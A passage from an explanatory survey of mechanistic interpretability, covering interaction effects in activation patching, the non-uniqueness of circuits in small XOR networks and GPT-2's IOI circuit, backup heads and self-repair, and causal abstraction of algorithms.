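Suppose the output is a1·a2, where a1 is 1 if the researcher patches the first component and 0 if not, and a2 is defined the same way for the second. Patching both components changes the output from 0 to 1, but patching either one alone leaves it at 0. The gradient is also zero at the baseline, where neither component is patched, so attribution patching misses the effect too. Two redundant pathways behave like this if the output is the damage from removing them.

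Patching random subsets of components gives nonzero effects here, but their size depends on how often the researcher changes each component. Suppose they change each one independently with probability p and fit the best additive model with a constant term. Changing component 1 then matters only in the fraction p of experiments that also change component 2, so the fitted effect of each component is p. For the same network, the estimated effects are (0.5, 0.5) with p = 0.5, (0.1, 0.1) with p = 0.1, and (0, 0) with single patching. Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise, but here the interaction shifts the estimates, and more data won't correct the shift.

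The researcher can represent the interaction by adding a column to A for each product ai·aj. In the example, the joint intervention then shows that the pair's coefficient is 1, and the two single effects are 0. A Hessian-vector product also detects the interaction. The Hessian of a1·a2 has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which shows that the slope for component 2 changes when component 1 changes.

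The number of columns grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs. Sparse recovery can still work if few of the terms matter. Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 components in which only four of the 2,080 single and pair terms were non-zero. Even with 256 measurements, no method without pair terms reached a held-out R² of 0.5. With pair terms, 64 or 72 measurements, depending on the intervention size, were enough to reach an R² of at least 0.95 and almost always identify the right pairs. Testing each pair separately would take 2,016 measurements. With access to gradients, one backward pass and 12 or 24 Hessian-vector products did as well, but only because the artificial response was exactly quadratic.

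Tests with added noise showed that identifying which pairs interact requires less precise measurements than estimating how strongly they interact. At the larger intervention size, the sparse method still identified the correct pairs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, but its predictions became unreliable above 0.05.

Adding pair terms can also mean that more explanations fit the same measurements. If every mask changes components 1 and 2 together, the columns for a1, a2 and a1·a2 are identical, so a response of 1 could come from either component alone or only from the combination.

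A design that separates all single effects can also fail to separate the interactions of two pairs. For example, suppose a researcher can push each of four components forwards (+1) or backwards (−1), and uses the eight masks in which a4 = a1·a2·a3. The columns for the four single effects are perpendicular. But a3·a4 = a3·a1·a2·a3 = a1·a2, because a3² = 1, so no analysis of these eight experiments can distinguish an interaction between components 1 and 2 from one between components 3 and 4. Adding one mask in which a4 = −a1·a2·a3 would separate the two explanations.

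In Erramilli's test of such confusion, an irrelevant component had the same pattern as a relevant one in all the masks used for fitting. A second set of masks, in which the two patterns differed, showed that the explanation using the irrelevant component was false. Erramilli leaves to future work a test of a false pair that shares its pattern with a true pair.

### Interactions in two language models

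The IOI circuit contains strong interactions. Erramilli ablated whole groups of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. On the original type of sentence, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than the 0.813 sum of the separate effects, because the backups matter much more once the name movers are gone.

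The interaction between the name movers and the two negative name movers was even larger. Erramilli measured it with mean ablation on eight variants of the sentence, with 128 pairs of names. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects simply added, removing both would have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. The negative heads suppress names that other heads have copied, and without the name movers there is little left to suppress. This interaction was the larger of the two in all eight variants, with both mean and zero ablation.

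In a second study, Erramilli removed 239 different subsets of these heads and tried to predict the results. An additive model had a held-out R² of 0.752. Adding an interaction between name movers and backups raised it to 0.774, while adding one between name movers and negative name movers instead raised it to 0.887. With all three possible pairs of groups, it was 0.907. So a head's effect in this circuit depends on which other heads are active, and no single number describes it. When Erramilli removed all three groups together, the single and pair effects left 0.319 of the change unexplained under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. The second study also used only one type of sentence.

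An experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B had the opposite result. Erramilli moved the activations at eight layers along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, in 401 combinations, and measured how much more probable the model made the opening words of a refusal than those of a compliant answer. For 128 unseen combinations at an unseen intervention size, the additive model had an R² of 0.983. Adding terms for all 28 pairs of layers raised R² to 0.984 but slightly increased the average error. The estimated improvement in that error ranged from −3.6% to +5.7%, so the pair terms may give no gain or a modest one.

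### Why successful steering does not identify a mechanism

The Qwen map predicts how to make the model refuse, but that doesn't show that the model itself uses those eight directions to decide whether to refuse. Similarly, researchers can make a model's answers more formal or polite by adding a steering vector to its activations, but that doesn't show that the model itself uses the vector's direction to decide how formal or polite to be.

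The preprint *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains the gap with a null space. For small changes, adding a vector v at one layer changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes from activations to logits. If Jv0 = 0 for some nonzero v0, then adding v + v0 has the same effect under this approximation. Good steering therefore can't show that v is the model's own representation of formality. The proof needs such a v0 to exist, but the evidence cited is that J often has a low effective rank in large networks. This implies that some directions have very little effect, but not necessarily that any have no effect.

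They also tested the idea on two language models by adding random vectors perpendicular to v. The scores for five traits hardly changed, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since a random direction among thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with any one trait, but it does mean that v isn't the only vector that steers well. In another test, two ways of extracting a sentiment vector gave partly opposite vectors (cosine −0.54) that still led to similar scores. This could also mean that neither vector influenced the scores much.

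Steering can also look successful while changing an estimate it should leave alone. In the small transformer trained on two hidden Markov models, Erramilli steered the model's estimate of one hidden state along a direction that mixed in the other. The squared error in the target estimate fell from 25.02 to 4.81, but movement in the estimate of the other state rose from 0.037 to 0.079.

### The choice of components and inputs

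Patching measurements can't determine which components to use, because each column of A already corresponds to a chosen component. If two neurons each have an effect of 1, the map is (1, 1). If the components are instead the diagonal between the two neurons and the direction at right angles to it, the map for the same network is (1.41, 0). Sparse recovery may therefore work well with one set of components and fail with another.

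Whether a computation involves interactions also depends on this choice. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles known programs into transformers. One program detected an A followed by a B, and the compiled network recorded the detection in an internal variable, the detector. An additive model was enough when the components included the detector. When they included only the variables for the current and previous tokens, an additive model explained about half of the detector's variance. Adding products of these variables brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit selected the right product. Erramilli then replaced the detector inside the network with each reconstruction. The version with products fully restored the network's output, but the additive version restored it only partly (R² of about 0.55).

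A trained language model has no compiler labels identifying the correct set of variables. One researcher may find an interaction between two heads where another, who divides the network into different components, finds a single component that does the same job. Both descriptions can predict the network's responses equally well.

Each entry in the effect map is an average over inputs, so the map also depends on the mixture of inputs, though each mixture has only one correct map. Suppose head A supplies the answer in one type of sentence and head B in another, each with an effect of 1. On an even mixture, both heads score 0.5, although only one of them supplies the answer in any given sentence. On a nine-to-one mixture, they score 0.9 and 0.1.

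## How many circuits fit the same small network?

GPT-2 small has far too many subsets of edges to test them all, but it is possible to test every subset in a network with a handful of neurons. In the peer-reviewed ICLR paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks this small and counted the explanations that fit.

They point out that circuit researchers usually assume uniqueness without saying so. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote about discovering "the circuit" for IOI. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the field's common gaps between claims and evidence, since researchers show that a circuit exists but claim that it is the only one.

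### Two ways to search

The networks were MLPs that learned logic gates with two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are only four possible input pairs. The main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and therefore 18 connections. Keeping or removing each connection gives 262,144 combinations.

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into a "where" (the circuit) and a "what" (the algorithm that it runs). Researchers can start with either.

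In the where-then-what strategy, they first find a circuit and then interpret it:

1. Run each candidate circuit by itself on the four inputs, and keep it if its answers always match the full network's, so that its circuit error is zero.
2. For each neuron in the circuit, choose a boundary, and read activations on one side of it as 0 and on the other side as 1.
3. Find the logic gates that each neuron could be computing from the neurons that feed into it. A choice of boundaries and gates that is consistent on all four inputs is an interpretation.

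Wang and colleagues worked in roughly this order on IOI.

In the what-then-where strategy, researchers start with an algorithm, such as the formula "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and look for it in the network. This formula has two intermediate variables, "A or B" and "not (A and B)". A mapping assigns a group of neurons to each variable. To test the mapping, researchers run the network on a source input and copy the activations of one variable's neurons into a run on a base input. They then check whether the network's output matches the formula's output when the same variable is given its value from the source input.

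Suppose the base input is A = 0, B = 0 and the source input is A = 0, B = 1. Replacing the base's value of "A or B" with the source's changes it from 0 to 1, while "not both" stays at 1, so the formula gives an output of 1. The network should also output 1, although the right answer for the base input is 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes. With four inputs, each variable has 16 base-source pairs, and a perfect mapping passes all of them.

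### What the searches found

In one XOR network, 85 circuits had zero circuit error. They averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The other strategy found 159 perfect minimal mappings (those with no unnecessary neurons) for only two candidate algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network, the one with 18 connections, in enough detail to see where the numbers come from. It has all four kinds of non-uniqueness that they identified:

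| What one fixes | What still varies | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| the behaviour | the circuit | 59 |
| one of these circuits | its interpretation | 24 |
| the network | the algorithm | 4 of the 56 formulas tested |
| one of these algorithms | its location | 2 or 4, depending on the formula |

The 59 circuits have 114,230 interpretations in total, an average of about 1,936 per circuit. A single circuit's count can be far from the average, and the circuit in the table has only 24.

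Some of the 24 interpretations differ in where they put the boundaries between activation values. The activation of one neuron in the first hidden layer is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A boundary at −0.003 separates the last case from the others, so the neuron seems to compute "not both", whereas a boundary at 0.321 separates the first case from the others, so the same neuron seems to compute "neither".

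Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. With one choice of boundaries, the two neurons that feed the output are never both 0 on any of the four inputs. The output neuron could then be computing either "not the first" or "the second but not the first", because these gates give different answers only when both neurons are 0.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the layer width from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. On average, each extra neuron per layer multiplied the number of interpretations by about 29 and the number of mappings by about 8.

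Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But it didn't make the explanation unique, and neither did training for a different length of time or with added noise.

They also examined a small part of a larger network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits in that part. The whole network has at least that many, because combining any of these circuits with the untouched remainder of the network gives a circuit for the whole.

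The counts of mappings are lower bounds as well. The 159 mappings cover only two algorithms, and the list of 56 formulas stops at a depth of three, although formulas for XOR can be arbitrarily long. Whether a count of circuits is a lower bound depends on the search. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subsets of them, and a search that skips the denser subsets to save time gives only a lower bound. The search that found 59 circuits did not skip them.

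*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up from ICLR 2026, looked for the conditions under which equivalent circuits arise, also using small MLPs and Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Uniqueness correlated only weakly with two training methods meant to make networks sparser: L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and orthogonalisation, which pushes weight vectors towards being perpendicular.

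Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. This makes the raw counts harder to interpret, because a high count can mean that a network has one mechanism and many parts that can be included in the circuit or left out without changing the answer.

### Outputs and interventions

The two strategies rely on different data. The circuit search ran each subnetwork in isolation and compared its outputs with the full network's, without changing anything inside the full network. It therefore shows that each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself, but not that the full network depends on any particular one of them.

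Matching XOR's outputs is also a weak requirement, because there are only four possible inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and so only 16 possible functions. The count of 85 does not show how many of those circuits would also pass a completeness test like Wang and colleagues'.

The 159 mappings are better evidence, because each passed interventions on the network itself. They show that several explanations of the same network can all have perfect IIA. But the IIA test swaps the neurons of only one variable at a time and inserts only activations that occur on one of the four inputs. Swapping two variables at once, or inserting other values, could rule out some of the 159.

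The total of 45,500 counts ways to assign gates to a circuit's neurons, while the total of 159 counts places for two algorithms that the researchers had chosen in advance. Because the totals count different things, comparing them doesn't show that interventions reduced 45,500 explanations to 159.

Additional interventions can help narrow down the candidate circuits. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found that, in another small XOR network, one set of neurons had better patching scores than its rivals, but several ways of wiring those neurons remained tied.

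### Do the explanations really conflict?

Méloux and colleagues describe the explanations they found as incompatible. Some are, but the detailed results for the second network suggest that others differ only in wording.

Two of the four formulas that fit this network are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". By De Morgan's laws, these are the same algorithm. Each variable in the second formula is the negation of a variable in the first, and the perfect mappings assign both variables to the same neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way. So the network has two algorithms rather than four, and six mappings rather than twelve.

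In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose the general principle that two interpretations are equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent. Merging equivalent explanations before counting them would better show how much researchers could really disagree.

The neuron that seems to compute either "not both" or "neither" is a different case. Its activation falls as more inputs are 1, so it roughly counts them, and each reading discards part of that information. The disagreement arises because the search allowed only logic gates as explanations. If it had also allowed counting, everyone could agree that the neuron counts the inputs.

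Disagreements about location can be real. For the first formula, "A or B" can be mapped perfectly to either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. Two researchers who choose different neurons can both correctly say that swapping their neuron has the same effect as changing "A or B". But if each says that their neuron is the only place where the network computes "A or B", they can't both be right, and the IIA results don't favour either claim.

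The two gates for the output neuron also conflict, since they predict different outputs when both of its inputs are 0. A researcher could try to settle this by forcing both neurons to 0 and looking at the output.

### Could sparsity choose between them?

A natural response is to prefer the smallest circuit. This preference rules out every circuit made of a smaller working circuit plus superfluous connections. There may be many of these if the follow-up study is right about simple tasks.

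Preferring the circuit with fewer neurons doesn't settle which of the two locations for "A or B" to choose, because both need the same number. The smallest circuit can also be incomplete, because it leaves out redundant pathways that the network uses.

"Smallest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit and uses a small Boolean network to show that they can pick out different circuits. The network combines the values of five components by XOR, so two components that always have the same value cancel out. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one can change the output. A method that removes components one at a time may therefore stop at a circuit that includes both, even though a smaller one would work as well.

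The weak correlation in the follow-up study suggests that researchers can't rely on ordinary sparsity penalties during training to produce networks with only one circuit. It doesn't show that preferring sparse explanations is useless, because that is different from training a sparse network.

### From four inputs to a language model

There are arguments both ways about whether these results extend to large networks. Language models have far more components, and the number of explanations grew quickly with width. On the other hand, language models learn many tasks, and learning several tasks reduced the number. A circuit in a language model also has to meet a stricter standard to count as faithful. Researchers may require it to match real-valued logit differences on thousands of prompts, which excludes far more candidates than matching four binary answers does.

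So it makes no sense to extrapolate the medians to GPT-2. But the small networks do show that the usual criteria don't guarantee uniqueness, since one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. A language model could only be an exception because of something specific about it or about the tests.

The MNIST result is some evidence that non-uniqueness persists with real data, but it comes from a small part of one network. Two later preprints examined language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-uniqueness in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

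### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Some researchers would reply that none of this matters much. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or let people manipulate it. If two circuits do this equally well, one can use either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes a related view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who want to judge interpretability by its success at well-chosen practical tasks rather than by internal metrics.

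*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a philosophical reason to expect more than one good explanation. The best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do with it. Someone who wants to make crude interventions may need less detail than someone who wants guarantees about a model's performance.

Méloux and colleagues say that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is used for prediction and control, but that it does if it is supposed to provide understanding. A person who asks why the network output 1 wants to know how it computed that output, and two conflicting accounts don't tell them, however well both predict it.

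Even under the pragmatic position, explanations have to agree on the effects of the interventions that people intend to make, though they can differ on everything else. The two gates for the output neuron predict the same output on every input to the network, but they predict different outputs if someone forces both of the neuron's inputs to 0. Anyone who plans to make that intervention needs to know which gate is right.

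For some uses, the choice of explanation itself matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preprint, accepts that explanations need not be unique and examines the problems that arise when someone submits one as evidence. A company that can choose among several well-supported circuits could submit the most flattering one.

Méloux and colleagues propose stricter criteria, or several complementary ones, for anyone who wants a unique explanation. But they allow that uniqueness may be unachievable without additional constraints, and compare this to sciences in which several valid theories coexist. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means the evidence doesn't settle which theory is true. In Newton's mechanics, for example, no experiment can show whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed.

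Researchers can set any neuron in a network to any value and see what happens. Many of the competing explanations of the small networks may fit equally well only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. An experiment could probably distinguish the two gates for the output neuron, but not the two versions of the XOR formula, because they make the same predictions under every intervention.

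## Which further interventions can tell redundant circuits apart?

A network with only two internal components can show how a new experiment separates circuits that all give the right output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in an appendix. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore always outputs X, and either component alone would be enough to produce that output. This is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes at once, each sufficient by itself.

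### Two copies of one input

The candidate circuits are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To get a circuit's prediction, one sets every component outside it to 0 and runs the rest. The notation do(A=1) means forcing A to be 1 whatever the input is. If A is outside the circuit, this doesn't change the prediction, because A stays at 0.

| Experiment | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
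| no intervention | X | X | X | X | none |
| do(A=0) | X | 0 | X | X | {A} |
| do(A=1) | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | {B} |
| do(B=0) | X | X | 0 | X | {B} |
| do(B=1) | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | {A} |

Without interventions, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which are interchangeable, and discards {A, B}, the only circuit that passes all five tests.

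Interventions on single components distinguish {A, B} from {A} and {B}. If all five experiments count equally and X is 1 half the time, {A} and {B} are each wrong in 20% of cases, while {A, B} is never wrong.

The intervention do(B=0) also eliminates {B}, because the circuit's output falls to 0 while the network still outputs X. Someone who favours {B} could object to do(A=1) as a test because A is outside that circuit, but this objection doesn't apply to do(B=0), since B is inside it.

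The two ablations, do(A=0) and do(B=0), would therefore have been enough to tell the circuits apart, provided researchers compared the measurements with what each circuit predicts. Researchers who only record effect sizes would miss the difference. Ablating A changes nothing in the full network, so A scores zero and the usual selection rule drops it. The same happens to B, which leaves an empty circuit that always outputs 0.

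Adding experiments never enlarges the set of perfect fits, but it can create a tie for best fit if no candidate fits perfectly. Suppose two explanations have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 on one experiment, and 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The first explanation fits better on the first experiment alone, but both have the same total error across the two experiments.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the questions here are the five equally weighted experiments, the permitted explanations are the subsets of {A, B}, and the error is the share of cases in which the outputs differ. The paper also distinguishes four kinds of failure, which the same network can illustrate:

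| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: too little data, or faulty statistics | The sample contains only runs with X = 0 and no intervention, so even the empty circuit looks perfect. |
| Misspecification: no permitted explanation fits well | Only one-component circuits are allowed, so the lowest possible error is 20%. |
| Non-identifiability: several explanations fit equally well | The researcher compares only outputs, so three circuits tie. |
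| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Ablating A has no effect, and the researcher concludes that A plays no part. |

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found apparent responses in its brain because they didn't correct for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. In one of the paper's experiments, classifiers trained on the layers of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. But no layer's classifier did significantly better than those trained on randomised copies of the model.

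Comparisons with randomised networks can expose false discoveries of this kind, but they wouldn't help choose between {A} and {B}, because both components really carry the signal. For redundant pathways, the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy to explain the problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same time, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle a moment later.

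The backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are like Billy's rock. According to Mueller, ablating one component at a time finds the first cause in such cases but misses the backup. But if the backup takes over completely, removing the first cause doesn't change the output, so this method misses the first cause too.

Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a later neuron's activation to 0.95 by itself, and both together raise it to 0.99. Removing either one lowers the activation by only 0.04. A researcher who keeps only neurons with effects above 0.1 would discard both.

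Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, as noising and denoising do for matched inputs. A component belongs in the causal graph if the behaviour changes when researchers either ablate it while it is active or inject a high activation while it is inactive. When X = 0, injecting a 1 into either A or B changes the output, so the second test finds both.

Some components affect a later component but have little effect on the output. Similarly, a hiker might duck because a boulder is falling and survive because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. A circuit search that keeps only what affects the final output can miss such causes.

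Changing the output measure can reveal components that the original measure missed. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A previous circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing in it explained what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the output measure. The new circuit contained earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

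In 2024, researchers knew of backups in large language models but had not shown that those models contain simultaneously sufficient components. As Mueller acknowledges, the effects of several components often just add up, and then each can be detected on its own.

### Backups or counterweights?

Research on backup heads began with the IOI circuit in 2022. A 2023 study found that later layers can also compensate for the loss of a whole attention layer, which it named the Hydra effect. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

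In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-2 small as Erramilli did. Removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

They also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the two-component network, suppose that B instead copies X only when A is 0, and that a third component, N, is always 0 and does nothing. B and N then both output 0 on every input, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Swapping their activations between inputs also changes nothing, because those activations are always 0. But if the researcher first holds A at 0, removing B changes the output and removing N doesn't. Forcing B to be 1 would also reveal its role, but B never has that value in the intact network.

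Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. They remove a known part of the circuit and score every other head by how much its ablation effect grows:

score of head u = (effect of ablating u after the removal) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

The researchers removed the three name movers and checked whether the eight known backups ranked highly among the remaining 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% figure fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method doesn't respond to just any damage of that size.

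Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the discrepancy remained. The method also needs a correct starting set. On eight other models, it completed circuits better than randomly chosen heads did, but that is a much weaker test.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. In their account, the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

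Removing a component entirely can't distinguish between these accounts, because it provides only one point on a curve. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength λ of the signal in a few important neurons, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A component that switches on should stay flat and then rise once enough of the signal has gone. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

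contribution = baseline + γ·λ, with γ below zero

In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on judging statements as true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

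This is good evidence that many components respond gradually, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups. The researchers selected the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They tested the lines at strengths halfway between those used for fitting, where another smooth curve could have fit just as well.

Both processes may occur together. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the text. The backup response grew as more heads were removed, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect.

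A counterweight usually has a negative effect in the intact model, so ordinary patching can find it, but a fully dormant backup has no effect there. Finding the backup requires a joint intervention or an unnatural activation.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching a component may be sufficient to change a model's decision even though ablating it leaves the decision unchanged. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this can happen without self-repair. The theorem applies to a simplified model in which the components' contributions add up to a score, and the sign of the score is the decision.

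Suppose a component contributes r to the score on the input under study and d on a second input that leads to the opposite decision. Patching in its value from the second input changes the score by d − r, while zeroing it changes the score by −r. The first change depends on the difference between the two contributions and the second only on r, so neither limits the size of the other.

For example, let two components each contribute −0.5 on the first input and 1 on the second, so the scores are −1 and 2. Patching either component on the first input changes the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating either one changes the score to −0.5, so the decision stays the same.

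Ablation can also reverse a decision that patching leaves unchanged. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs and the score on the first is −1, patching the component has no effect, but ablating it raises the score to +1.

Sufficiency without necessity, which Khemais attributes to redundancy, can also arise with a single component. If the component contributes −0.5 and 1 as before, and a constant of −0.5 is added to the score, the scores are −1 and 0.5. Patching the component reverses the first decision but ablating it to zero doesn't, because ablation changes its contribution by 0.5, only a third as much as patching does. A disagreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of a second pathway, though it is better evidence if several components can each reverse the decision when patched alone.

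The theorem assumes that ablating one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, which isn't true when a network self-repairs. Khemais's preprint illustrates the results in small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

### Testing the same candidates in stages

Informal experiments from 2026 show how well each kind of test can tell circuits apart in a trained network. They used the small XOR network in which one set of neurons had better patching scores than the other candidates. The experimenters listed every candidate circuit and narrowed the list to two sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44.

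| Test | What it separated | What remained undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the four standard inputs | working circuits from failing ones | several sets of neurons, each with several wirings |
| Outputs on noisy or much larger inputs | some weaker candidates, but not consistently | 34 or 44 |
| Changes to individual neurons | 34 slightly ahead of 44 | whether the small gap means anything |
| Swaps of the whole circuit, or of everything outside it | 34 from all other sets | the wiring of 34 |

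The output tests were inconclusive partly because different measures disagreed. Under noise, set 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely on one of the inputs, but set 34 gave the same final answer as the network more often. In a second network, trained without noise, set 44 was more robust to noise than a third set, 47, but set 47 did better on inputs far outside the normal range.

They then changed neurons that the circuit and the full network share, and compared the effects. With ordinary activation values, 34 matched the network a little more closely than 44. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons' outputs had levelled off. Changing the neurons outside the circuit was similarly uninformative. Ordinary values hardly affected the behaviour, so both sets passed, and extreme values disrupted it for every candidate.

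In the last stage, the experimenters treated each circuit as one large component and moved its activations between clean and corrupted runs. Several circuits were perfectly sufficient and necessary by this measure. The experimenters then swapped the activations outside each circuit. If clean activations outside the circuit restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, the circuit is incomplete. If corrupted activations there disrupt a clean run, the circuit depends on something it omits. Set 34 did best on both tests.

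All the leading wirings of set 34 had the same scores, even though some weren't contained in others. This makes sense because the swaps replaced neuron activations and never targeted individual connections. Path patching might separate some of the wirings.

### How many components must one change at once?

The OR example is easy because a single injection reveals each pathway. More generally, suppose there are n copies of X and the output is 1 if at least k of them are 1. To change the output, a researcher must ablate n − k + 1 copies together when X = 1, or inject a 1 into k copies when X = 0. With five copies and k = 1, this takes five ablations or one injection. With k = 3, it takes three ablations or three injections.

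If researchers don't know which components are redundant, the number of groups to test grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 groups of three and about 481 million groups of five. Ablating larger groups would cover more combinations per test, but it would also damage the model in other ways. Mueller concludes that testing every combination is intractable and suggests as a compromise a greedy search, which adds one component at a time.

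Gong and colleagues avoid testing combinations by starting from a known set. Scoring 141 heads takes 284 evaluations, two for each head and two that all heads share. But this method can fail if the backups also back each other up. If three copies feed an OR gate, removing the first leaves two, and ablating either alone has no effect. Both would score zero, so the scores couldn't guide a greedy search. The method works on the IOI circuit because the backups there replace one another only partly.

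Another option is to sample random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets the strict requirement that every set of components that includes the important ones must reproduce the output. There are too many such sets to check them all, so the method samples. This can catch omitted components whose effects cancel when all of them are removed together. It doesn't tell {A} and {B} apart in the OR example, though. {A} passes because {A} and {A, B} both output X, and {B} passes for the same reason.

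Random ablations also become less likely to expose redundancy as the number of redundant copies grows. If each component has an even chance of being ablated, a test has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five of five redundant copies, and about a 1 in a million chance of removing all twenty of twenty. In a large network, which pathways are redundant may also depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open how to find interventions that would tell redundant pathways apart.

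## Does matching a simple causal model single out one algorithm?

Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by checking that it responds to interventions as the network does. In the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, more than one algorithm passed every such test. How often this happens depends largely on how freely researchers can choose which activations represent each variable.

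### What counts as a match

Researchers write a proposed algorithm as a causal model, a graph of variables in which each variable is a function of the ones that feed into it. A network is a causal model too, with activations as its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some translation from activations to the algorithm's variables meets these conditions:

1. Running the network on an input and translating its activations gives the values that the algorithm's variables have on that input.
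2. Every possible state of the algorithm is the translation of some state of the network.
3. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva write the last condition as

π(do(v ← f)) = do(π(v) ← ω(f))

Here do(v ← f) means computing the activation v with f instead of its usual function, π translates activations into variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined abstraction between causal models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks.

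### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One candidate algorithm computes S = x + y, then outputs S + z. Another computes T = y + z, then outputs x + T. Both give the same output for every input, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs alone.

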